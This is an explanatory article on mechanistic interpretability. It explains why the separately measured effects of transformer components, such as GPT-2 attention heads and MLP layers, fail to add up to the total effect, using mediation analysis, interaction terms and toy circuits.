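# Why separately measured component effects in neural networks do not add up to the total

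## Component effects and the total they should explain

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. A standard experiment disables one part and counts the resulting change in the output as that part's contribution. The separate contributions often do not sum to the effect of disabling the parts together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI published in 2019. Disabling one layer lowered the model's score on a simple task by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

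The task was to complete a range of years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible ending is a number greater than 32. A researcher who measured the layers one at a time would underestimate the pair's combined effect. In other cases, measuring parts one at a time overestimates their combined effect. Because mismatches have different causes, it is hard to tell from the size of a mismatch alone what went wrong.

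### The residual stream, heads and logits

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The vector initially encodes the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

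In this literature, a component is any part whose output researchers can measure and replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a learned feature, which is a pattern of activity that a separately trained dictionary picks out. A component's activation is its output on a particular input. Heads and MLP layers all take the residual stream as input, so an early one can influence the answer in two ways. What it adds to the stream stays there until the end, and it also affects what later parts output.

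After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters usually track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the logit difference is the natural unit for a transformer, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it whatever the others add. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the logit difference is −4, and two components each add 2. Either one alone raises the probability of the right answer from about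 2% to 12%, and together they raise it to 50%. The effects add up exactly in logits, but the combined rise in probability is about 28 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate rises, entirely because of the softmax. Researchers therefore need to check the unit before looking for a mechanism to explain such a gap.

### What goes in place of an activation

Ablation disables a component by replacing its output with another value and then running the rest of the network. The result depends on the value researchers choose.

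Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a kind of constant, and they found zero ablation noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only what varies across the set, so what it removes depends on the choice of prompts.

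An average may still be a vector that no real input would produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that replacing activations with zeros or means pushes a model too far from activations it could actually have, and favours copying the activation from a run on another input. When that input is chosen at random, the method is called resample ablation. A single random draw is unreliable because the result can depend on which input is chosen. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and saw substantial variation between them.

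For more control, the researcher can pair a clean input that produces the behaviour, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", with a matched corrupted input that does not, such as "The Colosseum is in". Copying an activation from one run to the other preserves everything the prompts share, including that both are in English and both should be completed with a place.

Some experimenters corrupt the input by adding random noise to the token vectors instead of swapping tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's ordinary mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it was trained on, though they call their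 evidence tentative. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests another replacement, a constant tuned to harm the model's predictions as little as possible.

The choice of replacement activations can change the remainder as well as the individual effects. For the two layers in the year task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues first used mean ablation, with averages from prompts whose starting year ended in 01. When they instead copied activations from each prompt's own 01 version, the excess fell slightly, from 0.216 to 0.194.

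Paired prompts also allow patching in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and its effect is the fall in the score. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and its effect is the rise in the score. The total effect is the whole change in output between the clean and the corrupted input. Noising and denoising the same component can give very different numbers, because the component's effect may depend on the state of the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how denoising can also mislead. The corrupted run probably favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model weakens that preference and looks like a recovery.

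### Direct effects and ablation effects

Adding up component effects can mean computing either of two sums, and only the sum of direct effects has to equal the total.

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the final logits while all other components keep their values. Since the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the logits are almost a sum too. For the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied at Google DeepMind, the score of a token works out as

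logit = (1/σ) × Σ (component output · token direction)

Here σ measures the size of the final vector, and the token direction comes from the model's final weights. If the researcher keeps σ at its value from the intact run, each term is one component's direct effect, and the terms add up exactly to the logit.

Direct effects add up to the logit when the divisor σ is held fixed, but they may not when it is recomputed, because σ depends on every component. In a simplified case, the model divides by the vector's length. Component A writes 3 along the answer's direction and component B writes 4 at right angles to it, so the length is 5 and the logit is 3/5, or 0.6. With the divisor fixed, A's direct effect is 0.6 and B's is 0, which sum to the logit. Removing B and recomputing the divisor raises the logit to 3/3, or 1, even though B wrote nothing along the answer's direction. Measured this way,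 the effects are 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, which sum to 0.2 rather than 0.6.

The discrepancy is substantial in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text, first with the divisor fixed and then with it recomputed. The error in the fixed-divisor estimate was 49% of the recomputed effect's average size. After they retrained the model to work without the normalisation step, the error fell to 0%. In an ordinary transformer, the fixed-divisor effects therefore add up exactly to the logit in the run that took place, but each is a poor guide to what would happen if its component's output were removed, even with every other component frozen.

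Ablation effects are not guaranteed to add up to the total, with or without normalisation. A component's ablation effect is the change in output when researchers replace its activation and recompute everything downstream. This effect includes the responses of all later components, and those responses may change if researchers ablate a second component at the same time.

McGrath and colleagues measured direct and ablation effects for every layer of Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. They expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer deletes its contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The ablation effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers. They attribute the disagreement to later layers changing their outputs in ways that offset the loss, which they call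 self-repair.

### The remainder and its sign

For any set of components, the remainder is

remainder = effect of replacing the whole set − Σ effects of replacing each member alone

The remainder is positive when the separate effects sum to less than the joint effect and negative when they sum to more. If the set of components covers everything that differs between the clean and corrupted runs, the joint effect is the total effect. Researchers often compare the total effect with the summed effects of a short list of components they consider important, so the remainder also includes the effects of whatever the list omits.

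Three toy circuits show how the sign of the discrepancy arises. Each has two components, A and B, and outputs 1 when both work and 0 when neither does. In the additive circuit, each working component contributes 0.5. In the OR circuit, one working component is enough to output 1. In the AND circuit, both must work. Removal starts from the intact circuit, as in noising, and restoration starts from the fully corrupted one, as in denoising.

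| Rule | Experiment | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | Removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | Restoration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | Restoration | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | Restoration | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Removing either component of the OR circuit alone doesn't change the output, so neither appears to matter. Removing either component of the AND circuit eliminates the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the total. Restoring one component at a time reverses these results, because one component is enough to produce the output of the OR circuit but not of the AND circuit. We can therefore use the sign of the remainder to describe a circuit only if we know whether components were removed or restored.

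Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising find different components. They suggest that in real models, heads that duplicate one another's work resemble an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier head's output resembles an AND gate. In the year task, the removal remainder can be positive or negative. It is +0.216 for MLP1 and MLP2, the layers in the opening example (numbered from 0), which fits a partial overlap of function. It is −0.286 for MLP0 and MLP1, which is consistent with a chain in which the later layer processes the earlier one's output. In a larger set of components, positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a remainder near zero does not prove that the components act independently.

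### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

Researchers have tested many ideas about component effects on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues gave the model GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is Mary, and the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. Across 100,000 examples, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. For the corrupted version, they kept the sentence pattern but inserted three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is clearly right.

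A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which alters only the signal from one head to a chosen destination while the other heads keep their original outputs. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when they mean-ablated the heads outside this circuit.

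The heads fall into seven roles. In the table, L9H6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. The last column gives the average fall in logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs when Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised each head alone. A negative number means the model did better with that head noised.

| Role | Heads | Function in the task | Effect of noising one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it | 0.06 and 0.45 |
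| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Signal the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S is the subject) | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output | −0.47 to 0.38 |
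| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | −1.25 and −0.83 |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone | −0.36 to 0.34 |

The three name movers write the answer, and Wang and colleagues found that they have the largest positive direct effects of any heads. But they rank 10th, 12th and 142nd out of 144 by ablation effect, and removing one of them, L9H6, improves the score. When Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time, only one of the three stood out on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

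For the circuit as a whole, by contrast, the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. The 26 single-head effects behind the table sum to 5.66, but noising all 26 heads at once lowers the logit difference by 4.75, a remainder of −0.91. Noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, less than noising the circuit's heads alone. For the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit, the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect. Knocking out any single MLP layer other than the first left the model good at the task, but knocking out all of those layers together left it unable to do the task at all.

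A remainder can come from four sources. Components may interact, so that the effect of one depends on the state of another, as in the OR and AND circuits. Later computation may compensate when a component is removed, so the measured effect understates what the component did in the intact network. Many components may each contribute too little to pass a threshold or stand out from noise, but together supply a sizeable part of the total. Some computation may run through parts that nobody measured, such as the MLP layers in a study of attention heads, or the portion of an activation that a feature dictionary fails to reconstruct.

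## How one component interacts with the rest of the network

Four runs of a network are enough to measure how one component interacts with the rest of it. We write Y(a′, M(a)) for the output score Y when the network runs on the corrupted input a′ but the component M has its activation from the run on the clean input a.

Suppose a toy network's score is M × B, where B stands for everything else that the input changes. On the corrupted input, M and B are both 1. On the clean input, M is 2 and B is 3.

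| Run | M | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Corrupted, Y(a′) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising M, Y(a′, M(a)) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noising M, Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The total effect is 6 − 1 = 5, and it splits into three parts:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 2 − 1 = 1

PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 3 − 1 = 2

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change from giving M its clean activation while the rest of the network stays on the corrupted input. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the change from switching the input to clean while M stays at its corrupted activation. The interaction term (INT) is the extra change that appears only when both move. Adding the three lines cancels the two mixed runs and leaves Y(a) − Y(a′), so for any network and any component

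total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

The product M × B is the area of a rectangle with sides M and B. Lengthening one side alone adds a strip of area 1, and lengthening the other alone adds a strip of area 2. Lengthening both adds the two strips and the corner between them, which also has area 2.

Denoising M measures PIE. Noising M measures Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which equals PIE + INT, or 3 in the toy network. Noising B gives 6 − 2 = 4, which also includes INT. The two noising effects sum to 7 and the two denoising effects to 3, while the total effect is 5. With two components like these, the total effect minus the sum of the denoising effects is INT, and the total effect minus the sum of the noising effects is −INT. INT is +1 in the previous section's AND circuit and −1 in its OR circuit.

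"Direct" means something different here than in the previous section, where a component's direct effect was what its own output adds to the logits. PDE is the input's effect through every route except M, and PIE includes whatever later components do in response to M's clean activation.

### Origins in mediation analysis

Before anyone applied this arithmetic to neural networks, epidemiologists worked it out to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the effect through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug. This is denoising, with aspirin in the place of M.

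An ordinary trial cannot do this, because nobody observes how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The task is easier in neural networks because researchers can produce a model's output for the same sentence under any intervention they like, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought mediation analysis to language models.

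Interaction remains even when every effect is measured perfectly. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so the drug's direct effect and its indirect effect through the proteins are both zero. The treatment still works, and its whole effect comes from the interaction.

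Pearl proved that the total effect of going from a′ to a always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The two effects on the right are measured from different starting points. In the toy network, switching the input from clean to corrupted while holding M at 2 lowers the score from 6 to 2, so the reverse direct effect is −4. The indirect effect is 1, which gives a total of 1 − (−4) = 5. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the identity becomes the familiar sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The toy network is not linear, and its direct effect is 2 in one direction and −4 in the other.

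The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave interaction a separate term in a three-part decomposition in 2013 and a four-part one in 2014. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* lists the four parts as the pure indirect effect, a mediated interaction, a controlled direct effect and a reference interaction. The mediated interaction has the same formula as INT, a combination of four outcomes. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment when the mediator is fixed at a reference level chosen by the researcher. The reference interaction accounts for the difference between that level and the mediator's untreated value.

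If the reference level is M's corrupted activation, as in patching, the reference interaction is zero and three parts remain. If the reference level is zero, as in zero ablation, the toy network's score is always zero when M is held there, so the controlled direct effect falls from 2 to 0 and the 2 becomes reference interaction. So how much of an effect counts as interaction depends partly on the reference activation, even when the network and the two inputs are the same.

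Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl defines it with the rest of the system at the baseline, which makes it PIE. VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and defines the natural one with the rest of the system under treatment, which makes it PIE + INT. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is the more common experiment on transformers. Two papers can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same head and both be correct, whereas the terms "noising effect" and "PIE" are unambiguous.

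### Every component has a bypass

INT can be nonzero only if the input also reaches the output by a route around M. Transformers always have such a route. A GPT-2 layer adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream and then adds the output of its MLP. If M is a head, the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in its layer go around it. If M is an MLP layer, its input also continues along the stream unchanged. In language models such as Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so the route around a head also includes that layer's MLP.

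Patching M does not change the bypass. In a noising run, later layers receive M's corrupted output added to a stream that otherwise comes from the clean input. They apply softmaxes, MLPs and normalisation to this sum, so the effect of changing one part generally depends on the other.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues connect this structure to the recanting witness, an older problem in causal inference. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) defines a recanting witness as a variable that the treatment affects and that lies both on the path under study and on another path to the outcome. Isolating one path would require the variable to respond to the treatment along that path and behave along the other as if there had been no treatment. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, in a causal graph without hidden variables, researchers can recover the effect along a chosen set of paths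 from data if and only if there is no recanting witness.

The residual stream just before M fits the definition of a witness because M takes it as input and the bypass also carries it onward. To isolate M's path, M must receive the clean stream while the bypass carries the corrupted one, which cannot happen in one ordinary run. Denoising creates this combination by copying M's activation from a clean run into a corrupted one, so we can compute PIE in a network despite the witness.

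Whether M and its bypass B interact depends on the computation that follows them, not on the witness. In the toy network, the input can set M and B separately, with no shared variable between them, and INT is still 2. The transformer's architecture ensures that M has a bypass, but does not ensure that they interact.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a formula for how much the later computation makes M and its bypass interact. Let z′ be the residual stream at the point where M writes to it, in the corrupted run. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the corrupted and the clean run, and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. In the four runs, the stream at this point is z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram. Let Ψ be the function that takes the stream at this point to the final score.

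PIE is the change in Ψ along one edge of the parallelogram, from z′ to z′ + δ_M. The noising effect is the change along the opposite edge, where the bypass has its clean value. INT is the difference between them, so it measures how much the slope of Ψ in M's direction changes as the bypass moves. That is a second derivative, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. For the toy network the relevant second derivative is 1, δ_M is 1 and δ_B is 2, which gives 2 as before. The formula also sets an upper limit on the size of INT:

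|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the largest ‖∇²Ψ‖ on the parallelogram

The double bars around δ_M and δ_B denote their lengths, and ‖∇²Ψ‖ is the largest curvature of Ψ in any direction at a point. The formula requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives, and the softmax, normalisation and activation functions of GPT-2 and the other models in the study meet this requirement. Ψ includes the score, so measuring a probability instead of a logit difference adds curvature.

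Because INT contains the product of two changes, it shrinks faster than the other effects when the clean and corrupted inputs become more similar. Suppose both changes in the toy network were a tenth as large, with M going from 1 to 1.1 and B from 1 to 1.2. PIE and PDE would fall to a tenth of their size, and INT would fall to a hundredth, from 2 to 0.02. Its share of the total effect would drop from 40% to about 6%.

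INT is exactly zero if either M or the bypass stays the same between the two inputs. It is also zero if the effects of moving M and moving the bypass add over the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is affine there (linear plus a constant). INT can still be zero when none of these conditions holds, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how INT grows with distance in a real model. They took six heads with different roles in the indirect object task and moved each head's patched activation in steps from its clean to its corrupted value. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The formula doesn't guarantee proportional growth, because the average curvature can change as the parallelogram grows, so the result suggests that curvature is fairly even over the distances involved. INT was negative for the name mover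 L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

The same conditions explain why interaction is nearly absent from models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers often use these models to test methods for finding circuits, because they know in advance which components do what. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own directions of the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching M affects only the operations that use M's output. An interaction can arise only where such an operation combines M's output with another input that differs between the two prompts, as when it compares two counts.

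Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method can therefore do well on compiled models without having to handle the interactions found in trained models.

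### The no-interaction result of 2020

Vig and colleagues introduced mediation analysis to language models by studying gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" as the anti-stereotypical one. Their score was the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. They changed "she" to "he" and used each head's attention weights as the mediator.

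They found that the direct and indirect effects of a head summed approximately to the total effect, which they called surprising for such a nonlinear model. They proved that the sum is exact if a head's indirect effect is the same whichever pronoun the rest of the model receives. In the notation used here, this means that the noising effect equals PIE, or equivalently that INT is zero. They checked this condition on every head and every example in the Winobias data set. A line fitted to the two quantities had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. So the condition held well on average, but the line did not explain about a fifth of the variation across individual cases.

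Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the result to the choice of prompts. Changing one pronoun changes the activations very little, so δ_M and δ_B are both small, and so is the limit on INT. The small total effect may have helped too. In GPT-2 small, the swap raised the ratio of probabilities by about 25% on average. The ratio is an exponential function of the difference in log probability, and an exponential is nearly linear over such a small range.

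Vig and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the separate effects summed to far less than the total effect. They changed a profession to a gendered word, such as "nurse" to "man", and replaced the activations of single neurons at that word. In GPT-2 small the separate neuron effects summed to 4.0, while replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons act synergistically.

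Measuring effects as ratios can by itself produce a shortfall of that kind. In the paper's worked example, with the prompt "The nurse said that", the swap raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, or about 94-fold. Suppose 100 neurons each supplied an equal share of the change in the logit difference, with no interaction between them. Each neuron alone would raise the ratio by less than 5%, and the 100 separate effects would sum to about 4.6, while the total effect is 92.6. The real neurons may well interact too, but a sum of ratios cannot show how much. The experiment also shows that changing a single word can have a large effect.

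### Noising and denoising give different rankings

Researchers often rank components by their effects and treat the top-ranked ones as the circuit. If INT were negligible, noising and denoising would produce the same ranking. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all attention heads on five tasks, using exact patching rather than a faster approximation. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small.

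| Task | Difference between the clean and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | The same names change places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | The last two digits of the starting year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | Three new names, none repeated | 0.509 |

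They attribute the pattern to how similar in meaning the two prompts are. The two versions of the indirect object task are good evidence for this because they use the same model and sentences and differ only in the corruption. Across tasks, the amount of altered text does not predict the correlation well. The corrupted year prompt differs from the clean one by two digits, yet the correlation is only 0.513. The formula for INT contains the distances between activations and the curvature of the later computation, and neither is visible in the prompt text.

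The study also covered GPT-2 medium and XL and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the indirect object task with unrelated names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the year task. With correlations this low, a head's place in one ranking is almost no help in predicting its place in the other.

A low rank correlation can overstate the practical problem. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and if most of them have effects near zero, tiny interactions are enough to change their order without affecting which heads rank highest. This may also be why the gender bias task has a rank correlation of only 0.603 even though Vig and colleagues found little interaction. However, they patched attention weights, not the heads' outputs. One has to look at individual heads to find out whether the disagreement affects the important ones.

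### What the sign of the interaction shows about a head

The indirect object task allows such a check because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of its 26 circuit heads by other means, including knocking out whole groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured PIE and INT for every head in GPT-2 small on the same 1,000 prompt pairs used for the noising effects in the earlier table of roles. The table below shows eight of the heads, with their ranks among all 144.

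| Head | Role | PIE | INT | Noising effect | Rank by PIE | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
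| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The rankings by noising effect and by PIE differ even for the top heads. L8H6 has the largest noising effect of any head but ranks 133rd by PIE. L9H9 ranks first by PIE, but its noising effect is about a ninth of L8H6's.

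Heads that copy the answer tend to have a positive PIE and a negative INT. For example, the clean output of L9H9 carries the right name. In a corrupted run nothing else supplies that name, so restoring this head alone raises the logit difference by 2.575. In the clean run the same head adds much less, because the rest of the network already favours the right answer. The three name movers and five of the eight backup heads show this pattern, which resembles an OR gate.

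The previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name, have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. The S-inhibition heads come close, with PIE between −0.02 and 0.25. In the clean prompt "John" occurs twice, and L5H5 helps to signal the repetition. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so later heads do not use the signal when a researcher copies it in. Patching L5H5 therefore seems to do nothing in one experiment but lowers the logit difference by 1.082 in the other, a pattern that resembles an AND gate.

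The two negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. They push the score towards the wrong answer, and the rest of the clean network partly offsets that effect. The evidence that this is a separate pattern is weak, because the interaction is 0.365 for L10H7 but only 0.021 for L11H10, which has a PIE of −0.849.

Each ranking leaves out a different part of the circuit. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 26 heads, as many as the known circuit contains. The noising ranking includes all nine heads that detect the repetition (the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads), at ranks 2 to 26, but it puts the four backup heads that behave most like name movers at ranks 15 to 128. The PIE ranking puts those four at ranks 4 to 12 but keeps only one of the nine heads that detect the repetition, L5H5, at rank 19.

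Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show why denoising favours heads near the output. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies both components. Similarly, the large PIE of L9H9 includes the effects of the heads that determine where it attends, so 2.575 does not measure the head's own share of the task.

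The signs are also less informative than they look. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs exceeds the size of its mean. The averages over 1,000 pairs are precise, but for many heads they don't describe a typical prompt. INT compares a head with the rest of the network as a whole, so a negative value does not identify the overlapping component. For example, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have a negative INT, yet their noising effects hardly change when the name movers are removed.

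### Close prompts reduce interaction and hide heads

Choosing very similar prompts can make INT almost disappear, but it can also hide components that rank highly with other prompts. With the names-swapped version of the indirect object task, INT is almost gone and the two rankings nearly agree. However, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the noising ranking then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the output of a head that signals repetition differs much less between the two runs, and patching it has little effect.

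Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the corrupted prompts for exploration, because these isolate what a component responds to, and broad changes for confirming a circuit, which should vary everything the proposed circuit depends on. For the indirect object task, swapping the positions of the names traces the identity of the right name but not its position, so finding every relevant component requires replacing all the names. They note that narrow changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. This fits the formula for INT, since the two methods must converge as the activations get closer.

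Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to measure and interpret INT instead of trying to remove it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who make the same case in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* for medicine, where statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance. A researcher who has already noised every head has the clean and corrupted runs, and needs only one denoising run per head to compute INT, which is 144 more runs per prompt pair for GPT-2 small. If a head's INT is small, noising and denoising give similar estimates of its effect on those prompts, but the head may still matter a great deal for a difference that the two prompts do not contain.

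## Interactions among several components

INT does not show which other components a component interacts with. To find out, researchers have to patch components together. Let E(S) be the fall in the score when we noise every component in the set S at once. For two components, the cross-interaction is

xINT(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

This is the remainder for a pair, such as the +0.216 for MLP1 and MLP2 in the year task. It is also the amount by which noising either A or B changes the other's effect.

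### Expanding a joint effect

With three components, each pair has its own xINT, and the three together have one more:

xINT(A, B, C) = E(A, B, C) − E(A, B) − E(A, C) − E(B, C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

This is the part of the joint effect that is left after we subtract the single effects and the pair terms. Moving everything else to the other side gives

E(A, B, C) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + xINT(A, B) + xINT(A, C) + xINT(B, C) + xINT(A, B, C)

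Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. For any set C of components,

E(C) = Σ E(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the single components M in C, and the second over every subset T with two or more members. Each xINT(T) is an alternating sum of joint effects, with a plus sign for T itself, a minus sign for subsets with one member fewer, and so on. When we add up all the terms, the effect of every subset smaller than C appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and cancels, which leaves only E(C). Mathematicians call this Möbius inversion. It holds for any network, because each term is defined as the part of T's joint effect that the terms for its smaller subsets don't account for. We have to find out by experiment how many of the terms are large.

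Four toy circuits, each with three components, illustrate the terms. Each circuit outputs 1 when all three components work and 0 when none do. The majority circuit outputs 1 when at least two components work.

| Rule | Each single effect | xINT of each pair | xINT of the triple | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

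Testing every component and every pair in the OR circuit would reveal no effect. The triple's xINT is +1 for both OR and AND, so its sign does not distinguish them, although the sign of a pair's xINT can.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give another case that pairwise interactions cannot explain. Their example outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and they replace missing inputs with random bits. Restoring one or two inputs leaves the prediction no better than chance, and restoring all three makes it perfect. If we start with all inputs missing, the single-input and pairwise terms are therefore zero, and the three-way term accounts for the whole effect. Some Shapley interaction indices for pairs return zero in this case, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs.

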